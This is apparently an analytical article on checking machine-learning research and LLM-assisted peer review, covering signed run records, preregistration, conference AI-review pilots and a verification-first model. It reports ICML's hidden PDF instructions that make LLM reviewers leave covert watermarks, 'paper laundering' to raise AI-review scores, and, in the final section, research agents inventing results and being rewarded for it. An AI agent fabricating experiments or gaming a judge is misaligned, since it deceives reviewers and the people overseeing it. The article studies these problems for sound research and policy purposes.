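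They have also built K-Veritas, a system designed with these properties in mind. The author puts "kveritas run" in front of the usual training command. The program then records the printed scores and measures processor, memory and graphics-card use every second. It also calculates a digest of the code, the output and other files. A digest is a short string that changes if anyone alters the file. At the end, the program combines everything into a single 64-character digest and sends it to a server, which signs it.

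The probability that a false record passes the check is at most

ε_sig + ε_hash

where ε_sig is the chance of forging the signature and ε_hash is the chance of finding two records with the same digest. Both are practically zero. But "false" here only means different from what the program observed. If the program observed a sham, the record of the sham is genuine.

In the example with 20 training runs, an attestation could distinguish world A from world B. The server registers every run as it ends, including failed and interrupted ones, and the signed report gives the total and the number the author kept. The report would show one run in world A and 20 in world B, provided that the team did all of its runs under the observer.

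A team could avoid this by making its 20 runs without the observer, noting the best seed, and repeating that run under the observer. The report would then truthfully show one observed run with a score of about 94.1%. The deception requires only one extra run. Keita and Homan acknowledge that the observer does not cover runs made outside it. A conference could make this trick harder by issuing the seed, perhaps from a public lottery, only after the team registers its code. If a team registered its code repeatedly to get a better seed, those registrations would be on record.

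The program also passes false data, because it is not allowed to read the dataset. The dataset's digest shows that the file has not changed since the run, not that the patients in it are real. A badly designed experiment gets the same signature as a good one. An author can also write a script that keeps the graphics card busy for hours and then prints scores the author chose. K-Veritas checks whether the hardware readings move together as they would in a single computation, but Keita and Homan report no test of how often this check detects a faked run.

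An author who controls the machine can go further and feed the program false readings through a compromised operating system, a virtual machine or altered firmware. Software alone cannot prevent this. Anyone who stole the server's signing key could also sign any record. Keita and Homan plan to add hardware-based protection. Their main argument is that forgery would take more than a text editor, but for a small model, the computing needed may cost very little.

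The signature does not show how much the program observed. One published record covers an evaluation that lasted 1.8 seconds, with no measurable use of the processor or graphics card. According to the report, there was too little activity to judge, but a reader who checked only that the signature was valid would miss this.

Keita and Homan therefore propose a requirement that their own system would meet. They say that any other system with the six properties would be equally valid, and that an independent non-profit should maintain the standard. K-Veritas had 43 public records when they wrote, which shows that the software works for cooperative authors. Someone without a stake in it would have to try to cheat it to find out how well it resists dishonest authors.

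### Plans filed in advance

In a registered report, a journal reviews the researchers' preregistered plan before they collect results and agrees to publish the study whatever the outcome, as long as they follow the plan. Keita and Homan note that machine-learning workshops have tried reviewing plans this way.

Readers can detect some selective reporting by comparing a paper with its plan. If the plan lists five measures and the paper reports three, the reader knows that two are missing. Without the plan, the paper might give no sign that those two existed. A plan also prevents honest researchers from drifting towards whichever analysis gives the best result.

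Registered reports also give an author less to gain from a favourable result, because the journal has already promised to publish. The author may still be tempted to skip the work, since inventing the results, favourable or not, could save months.

In the training example, the team in world B could file a plan to make one run and report whatever score it produces, then make 20 runs and report the best as the only one. It could even make the runs first and file the plan afterwards, since the date on a plan shows when the team filed it but not when the work began. As Keita and Homan put it, preregistration commits the plan but does not bind the execution. They recommend using it together with attestation, so that the number of runs in the plan could be compared with the number the observer saw and recorded in the signed record.

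### Which hidden facts does each measure expose?

| Measure | Experiment never run | Runs left out | False data | Code that differs from the paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions to the author, without samples | No | No | No | No |
| Fresh cases for the released model | Only if the score is wrong | No | Only if the score is wrong | Only if the score is wrong |
| New training runs with new seeds | Only if the average score is wrong | Their effect on the score, but not their number | Only if the average score is wrong | Only if the average score is wrong |
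| Interactive proof with the verifier's own samples | No | No | Only if the claimed property is false | No |
| Attestation | Yes, barring a sham run or a compromised machine | Only those made under the observer | No | Only if a reader inspects the recorded code |
| Preregistration or registered report | No | Planned analyses missing from the paper | No | No |

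## How far does the limit apply to LLM-assisted peer review?

Applying the limit to peer review requires four assumptions: the reviewer sees only text, the verdict is about soundness, authors can produce the same text whether or not the work is sound, and nothing happens after the verdict. Each is partly true. How far the limit holds depends on what venues allow reviewers to do with LLMs and what reviewers do despite the rules.

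### Pilots, policies and estimates

The first large trial took place at the 2026 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), which gave every main-track submission an AI review alongside the human ones. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) reports 22,977 submissions. In a follow-up survey described in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, respondents preferred the AI reviews on six of nine criteria, including spotting technical errors, but also thought them more likely than the human ones to contain technical errors and to dwell on minor issues. The respondents included authors, the only people likely to know the hidden facts, but an author with unsound work has little reason to point out that the AI review missed the problem.

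The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) ran two policies in 2026. One banned LLMs from reviewing, and the other let reviewers use them to understand papers and polish reviews. To detect violations, ICML hid instructions in the PDFs telling any LLM that read them to put a covert watermark in its review. It flagged about 1% of all reviews as breaking a ban that the reviewers had agreed to, and rejected 497 papers as a result. *Twice-Told Critiques* (Gusev, 2026) cites a randomised trial at the same conference, in which the permissive policy made reviews 5.5% to 7% longer and left scores and decisions almost unchanged. That trial compared two policies, so it provides little evidence about reviews that an LLM writes alone.

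In May 2026, Fichtl, Ellinger and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities*, collected the rules for reviewers at 111 leading venues.

| Policy on reviewers' use of AI | AI conferences | Medical journals |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | 13 | 28 |
| Partly allowed | 32 | 18 |
| Venue runs its own AI reviews | 1 | 1 |
| No policy | 17 | 1 |

Of the 18 medical journals that partly allow AI, 15 forbid reviewers to upload the manuscript. Reviewers who follow this rule can use an LLM to tidy their prose but not to read the paper.

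Nobody knows exactly how many peer reviews LLMs have written. Pangram, which sells an AI-text detector, classified 21% of the 75,800 reviews for ICLR 2026 as fully AI-generated. Saha, Juneja and colleagues (2026), in *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable*, tested this detector on reviews of known origin. It flagged 98.3% of the fully AI-generated reviews and none of the purely human ones, but it also wrongly flagged 3.1% of the human reviews that an LLM had only polished.

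Those error rates alone would not change the estimate much. Even if an LLM had polished every human review at ICLR, a true share of about 19% would produce the reported figure:

0.983 × 0.19 + 0.031 × 0.81 ≈ 0.21

Reviews in which a person supplied a few points and an LLM expanded them are harder to classify, because people disagree about whether they count as AI-written. Estimates also depend on the detector. MELD, the detector Gusev used, flags about 45% of ICLR 2026 reviews, but it also flags 39.5% of human reviews that an LLM has polished. Pangram's figure is therefore the better estimate of reviews that an LLM wrote outright.

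### Does the reviewer see only the text?

Some AI reviewers have access to much more than the manuscript's text. Kim and colleagues gave theirs the manuscript, figures, supplementary files, web search and a command line. Authors had submitted code with 74% of the papers, and the AI reviewers had instructions to run it if they could.

One of these papers proposed a method for simulating molecules and described it as robust. An AI reviewer found the step in the code that solves the central equation, gave it a degenerate input and got an error. The manuscript describes no safeguard against such inputs, so a reader of the text alone could have suspected that the program would fail but could not have confirmed it. Another AI reviewer used the code to support a complaint that a paper's equation and algorithm were ambiguous. The scientist who assessed this complaint was impressed and admitted that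 they don't regularly check code because it takes too long.

The strict form of the limit doesn't apply to these AI reviewers, because they had access to the released program as well as the text and could find bugs in it. They still could not count the training runs that a team did not report.

More material also gives a reviewer more to lose track of. In 37 comments, the assessors noted that an AI reviewer had called something missing when it was in the paper. One AI reviewer objected that a study of air pollution in China had not corrected a known bias in climate models, although the manuscript included an equation for the correction and several lines explaining it. Kim and colleagues attribute such errors to the way these agents summarise earlier reading when their context window fills up, which discards details.

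### Is the verdict about soundness?

Reviewers judge many things besides soundness. In *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority*, Wang, Spinde and colleagues (2026) drew ten criteria from 13 sets of reviewing guidelines and asked whether each has a reliable answer when the venue makes its decision. They rate only completeness of reporting as relatively reliable. They consider the answers limited for soundness, methods, coverage of the literature, reproducibility and ethics, and say no reliable answer exists for novelty, importance, fit with the venue and clarity.

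The last group depends little on hidden facts. Readers disagree about clarity because they have different backgrounds, and a paper's impact lies in the future, so no laboratory log would settle either question. Hidden facts matter for soundness, reproducibility and some questions of ethics, such as whether patients gave consent. A text-only reviewer can therefore be useful on much of what venues ask about, including clarity, which anyone can judge from the manuscript alone.

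The trouble starts when a venue or a product combines everything into one number. Georgantas (2026), in *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck*, evaluates AIPR, a commercial system he founded, which reads a manuscript and scores it from 0 to 100 as follows:

(4 × novelty + 2 × rigour + 4 × applicability + clarity + 0.5 × citations) / 11.5

Rigour makes up 17% of the total score. If the system were given information about the 19 missing runs in world B and lowered the rigour score from 80 to 20, the total would fall by about ten points. The scores in Georgantas's sample are so close together that this could move a paper from the top fifth to the bottom fifth. A system given only the manuscript has no basis for lowering the rigour score, so the paper keeps its high total.

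### Can authors produce the same text either way?

Most authors may be honest, but nobody has measured how many disguise unsound work. If few do, the information gap depends mainly on whether honest mistakes leave traces in the manuscript. An impossible average is visible in the text, but an unnoticed coding bug or data leakage may leave no trace.

LLM writing tools may be removing some of the traces. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* describes an experiment in what it calls paper laundering, in which an LLM was given a paper's source file and an AI review of it, and rewrote the paper without doing any new science. AI reviewers scored the rewritten papers 0.45 points higher than the originals. The rewritten papers were also 6.5% more similar to one another than the originals were. Authors can do this openly, since it breaks no current conference policy.

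A program that rewrites a paper using only the paper and a review of it receives no new information about what happened in the laboratory. By the data-processing inequality, if every author used the same program, the distance D between sound and unsound manuscripts could shrink but never grow. Whether it shrinks much in practice is unknown because the experiment measured scores and similarity, not how well anyone could detect unsound work.

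### What happens after the verdict?

Problems that peer review misses can still be found after a paper is public. Hospitals' denials and a failed audit led to the Surgisphere paper's retraction within two weeks, and the Toner-Rodgers preprint was withdrawn after six months. But both papers had attracted exceptional attention. A routine paper may never interest anyone enough to repeat the experiment, and a replication can fail for reasons other than a fault in the original work.

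Evidence that emerges after publication affects how much harm a wrong acceptance does, even though it can't change what a reviewer could have known from the text. The prospect of exposure may also discourage some authors from trying to deceive reviewers. A venue with strong checks after publication can therefore tolerate a larger gap between what authors know and what reviewers can learn from the text than a venue whose acceptances employers immediately use to decide whom to hire.

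Wang and colleagues propose a different kind of correction, aimed at unreliable reviews. They say someone else should check that a reviewer's judgment is clear and well supported before it can influence a decision. Authors should also be able to challenge the judgment, and the record should show when an influential review turns out to be poorly supported. These measures would probably help against mistaken complaints. But when a problem is hidden, the person checking the review has the same manuscript as the reviewer and no better grounds for an objection.

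### What can agreement with human reviewers show?

Kim and colleagues made the most thorough comparison with human reviewers. They recruited 45 scientists, who spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and related journals. The scientists judged whether each criticism was correct, significant and supported by enough evidence. They also picked the best and worst human review of each paper.

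| Reviewer | Criticisms rated correct | Criticisms rated correct, significant and well supported |
|---|---|---|
| Best human | 92.3% | 48.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 50.2% |
| Worst human | 79.1% | 36.2% |

The AI reviewers were wrong more often than the best human, but a larger share of their correct criticisms were significant. In the last column, only GPT-5.2 differs from the best human by more than chance would explain. The comparison probably favors the AI reviewers, because their instructions limited them to five criticisms and told them to raise only significant problems. The human reviewers had no such limit and also listed minor points, which lowered their percentages.

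The guidelines did not require the scientists to open the papers' code or data. The scientists counted a criticism as correct if the problem existed in the paper. They rated about 36 criticisms per paper in roughly three hours, which left little time to audit the experiments. They also rated only the problems that reviewers had raised, so missing a hidden problem did not count against a reviewer. The study is therefore good evidence about the quality of the comments, but it provides almost no evidence about how many of the 82 papers were sound.

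Experts can fault a reviewer for requesting evidence that a paper leaves out, as one of the complaints shows. GPT-5.2 objected that a particle physics paper did not give enough detail for outsiders to reproduce its analysis. The assessor agreed that the information was missing but called the comment irrelevant because researchers at CERN, the European physics laboratory, keep such details internal. Kim and colleagues list this as an example of AI reviewers not knowing a field's norms. The assessor was right by those norms, but an outside reader still cannot check the analysis.

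Georgantas compared AIPR's scores with the decisions on 300 papers submitted to ICLR 2026, half of which the conference had rejected. Running on the small model GPT-5.4-mini, AIPR reached an area under the ROC curve of 0.82, meaning that a randomly chosen accepted paper outscored a randomly chosen rejected one about 82% of the time. The conference had rejected 90% of the papers in the lowest-scoring fifth. AIPR's scores correlated with the reviewers' average rating at 0.52. Georgantas has a commercial interest in the result, but he fixed his hypotheses in advance and released the scores and analysis code.

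Some AI scores do worse. On 50 other ICLR papers, Fichtl and colleagues found a correlation of 0.62 with human scores for GPT-5 but almost none for the open-weight model Llama 4 Scout, which gave accepted and rejected papers the same average score of 8.0. Human verdicts are also noisy. In 2014 and again in 2021, the NeurIPS conference had two committees judge the same set of papers, and both times one committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted.

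Even a perfect match with the reviewers would leave the AI with their blind spots, because they read the same manuscript. Suppose the reviewers' ratings have a correlation of 0.5 with the papers' actual soundness. If an AI score has a correlation of 0.52 with the ratings, its correlation with soundness can be anywhere in the range

0.52 × 0.5 ± √((1 − 0.52²)(1 − 0.5²))

or from about −0.48 to 1. Agreement at this level rules out very little. If the text is equally likely whether or not the work is sound, the AI and the reviewers all have a correlation of zero with soundness, however closely they agree with one another.

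Georgantas similarly attributes some of the system's worst mistakes, in which weak papers scored high, to defects it could not detect because it cannot run experiments. He knows about those defects only because human reviewers objected to them. If the reviewers had missed them too, his method would have counted the high scores as successes.

### Why several AI reviewers may add little

Adding one AI reviewer to a human panel brings new criticisms. In the study by Kim and colleagues, 26% of the AI reviewers' criticisms were ones that no human had raised, and the scientists rated 82% of these as correct. One AI reviewer made about 27% of the criticisms that a given human reviewer made, close to the 26% for a second human reviewer.

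Additional AI reviewers contribute less than the first because their criticisms overlap. Three AI reviewers together made 46% of the human's criticisms. If each had independently had a 27% chance of making any given criticism, the three would have made about 61%. Part of the shortfall arises because some problems are easier to spot than others, which would affect independent reviewers too. But the AI reviewers also agreed with each other more often than humans did. When Kim and colleagues paired every criticism by one AI reviewer with every criticism by another, 21% of the pairs made the same point, compared with about 3% for two humans.

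This measure exaggerates the contrast, because longer reviews produce a larger share of mismatched pairs. Even two identical lists of four different criticisms match in only four of their 16 pairs, or 25%. Human reviews had about twice as many criticisms as AI reviews, which lowers the human figure.

Gusev avoids most of this problem by dividing the number of shared criticisms by the number in the shorter list. He used an LLM to extract and match criticisms in reviews that venues had received. Between ICLR 2026 and ICLR 2027, the average overlap between two reviews of the same paper rose from 12.0% to 21.3%. Reviews did not get shorter, but the average number of new criticisms a third review added to the first two fell from 6.12 to 5.46.

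AI-written reviews seem to account for part of the rise. Two reviews of the same paper overlapped 4.5 percentage points more when the detector flagged both than when it flagged neither. To test whether style explained this difference, Gusev had an LLM rewrite old human reviews without changing their substance, which raised overlap by less than one percentage point. However, overlap between unflagged reviews also rose, from 10.8% to 14.5%, and Gusev doesn't claim that LLMs caused the increase. Both years' figures come from the discussion phase, so the final reviews may differ.

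Overlap between reviews matters most when an editor counts the favourable ones. Suppose a reviewer raises no serious objection to 90% of sound papers and 60% of unsound ones. One favourable review then multiplies the odds that a paper is sound by 1.5, which raises an 80% chance to 86%. Five independent favourable reviews would multiply the odds by about 7.6 and raise the chance to 97%. If the other four repeat the first, the chance stays at 86%. If the only possible problem can't be detected from the manuscript, the chance stays at 80% even after five independent favourable reviews.

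### Verification first

*Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI* (You, Cao and Gurevych, 2026) argues that AI should help reviewers check claims instead of imitating their reports or predicting their scores, and supports this with a small mathematical model.

Each paper has a true scientific value T, and the venue gives it a score S. With probability q, reviewers obtain decisive evidence and the score equals T. Otherwise they rely on surface signs, such as benchmark gains or technical-looking prose, and the score is T + Δ. The error Δ averages zero and is unrelated to T. The chance of a check depends on how much checking the community can afford:

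q = min(1, B / (R × C))

R is the number of claims that arrive in a given period, C is the effective time needed to check one, and B is the total time available for checking. If 10,000 papers arrive, each takes ten hours to check, and reviewers have 50,000 hours in total, q is 0.5.

The main result is a formula for the correlation between score and truth:

ρ = 1 / √(1 + (1 − q)²r)

where r is the variance of the error divided by the variance of the true value. With r = 1 and q = 0.5, the correlation is 0.89. If submissions double and nothing else changes, q drops to 0.25 and the correlation to 0.80.

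This formula does not follow from the assumption as stated. It treats the score as an average of T and T + Δ, as if every paper got half a check, but the assumption is that some papers get a full check and the others none. The error then has variance (1 − q)Var(Δ), so the square disappears:

ρ = 1 / √(1 + (1 − q)r)

The two correlations become 0.82 and 0.76. The correction strengthens the argument, because scores track the truth less well than the original formula implies.

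The second result is about authors, who divide their effort between real scientific work, e, and making the paper look good, 1 − e. An author's payoff is

f(e) + (1 − q)γ(1 − e)

where f is the return on real work and γ is the return on appearances when nobody checks. Real work stops altogether once (1 − q)γ is at least f′(0), the return on the first bit of it. As an invented example, let f(e) = 2e − e² and γ = 3. Authors then put 70% of their effort into real work if reviewers check 80% of papers, 25% if they check half, and none if they check a third or fewer. The threshold does not depend on r, so a venue's scores can still look reliable when its authors have already lost the incentive to do careful work.

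You et al. call the collapse mathematically inevitable if claims and easily produced imitations grow exponentially while checking capacity stays fixed. That is a strong condition, and AI may well increase capacity too. The model also assumes that a check reveals the whole truth, that reviewers choose papers to check at random, and that an author who fails a check loses only the benefit of looking good. Reviewers who checked the most suspicious papers first, or venues that punished fabrication, could keep authors honest with fewer checks.

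The model is most useful for deciding what counts as a check. It defines the effective cost as C = c/κ, where c is the ordinary cost and κ, between 0 and 1, measures how decisive the evidence is. Another reading of the manuscript may cost only a few cents, but its κ is zero for hidden facts, so no number of readings can verify them. For those facts, the argument supports spending on code, data and signed records rather than on better readers.

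### Stop automating, or use AI as a cheap check?

*Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* argues that today's AI systems should not write reviews. It sets two minimum conditions. AI reviews must preserve the variety of expert opinion, and authors must not be able to raise their scores without improving the science. Current systems fail the first condition because their reviews are repetitive. Claude, for example, used the phrase "how does the method handle" in its reviews of 21.7% of papers. The systems fail the second because "paper laundering" lets authors raise their scores this way. Even if a system met both conditions, it would still be unclear who is responsible when an AI review is wrong.

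The strongest part of this case is that gaming an AI reviewer takes little effort and is legal, while acceptance can make a career. But the second condition is stricter than it looks. No text-only judge, human or AI, can fully meet it, because such a judge has to give an invented experiment the same credit as a real one if the two read alike. Meeting the condition literally would require outside evidence as well as better evaluation of AI.

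The argument for AI review is that it can check what the text does show with little effort. The best systems already catch most planted numerical and mathematical errors, and the scientists in the study by Kim and colleagues most often praised the AI reviewers for statistical and methodological rigour. Human reviewers often lack the time for such work. Georgantas proposes using low scores to choose papers for a second look by a person, so a false alarm would lead only to some extra reading. He estimates that, at ICLR's actual acceptance rate, about 96% of the lowest-scoring fifth would be rejects, compared with 73% of all submissions.

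His study also suggests that venues need little special software for this. A one-paragraph prompt to GPT-5.4 separated accepted from rejected papers almost as well as his full system on the same model (0.80 against 0.87, a difference that could be due to chance). But the full system's scores were much more consistent, typically varying by 0.7 points between runs on the same paper, compared with 2.8 for the simple prompt. Consistency helps an editor sort a queue, but it doesn't show whether a paper is sound.

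The case for using AI review as a quick check is convincing as long as it can only raise concerns. An editor can verify a complaint about a wrong equation in minutes. A high score gives the editor nothing to verify, but a busy editor may still treat it as a reason to skip the harder checks. AI review used only for complaints fits well with putting verification first, because the time it saves can go into examining code and data.

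### When an AI judge's score trains the author

Developers of AI research agents can also use a judge's score to pick an agent's best papers, or as a reward in training. Facts that the judge can't verify from the text matter more in these uses than in ordinary peer review, because the process actively selects for whatever raises the score.

Suppose an agent invents results in 10% of its drafts, and these drafts score one standard deviation higher on average because the results are tidier. If scores otherwise follow the same bell curve, about 33% of the drafts in the top-scoring tenth will contain invented results, as will about 56% of those in the top-scoring hundredth. A better reader of the text could not correct this. Training on the selected drafts would teach the agent to invent results more often, so the next round would start with a higher share of drafts containing them.

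The effect occurs even when invented results look only as good as real ones. The judge then gives both the same reward, so an agent that also has to save computing time will learn to skip the experiments. The Jr. AI Scientist system already showed the first step when it added ablations that nobody had run and its review score rose. You et al. mention a similar weakness in an AI assistant that checked authors' answers to a NeurIPS checklist in 2024. Authors could pass its checks with made-up justifications.

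Unlike most journals, developers control the machines that run the experiments. They can record every run where the agent can't access the record, and withhold the reward from any paper whose numbers don't match it. In the test by Luo and colleagues, logs greatly improved an AI auditor's accuracy, but the auditor still missed a third of the cases of post-hoc selection. A reward that depends on such an auditor would still go to some unsound papers, and an agent could learn which kinds the auditor misses.
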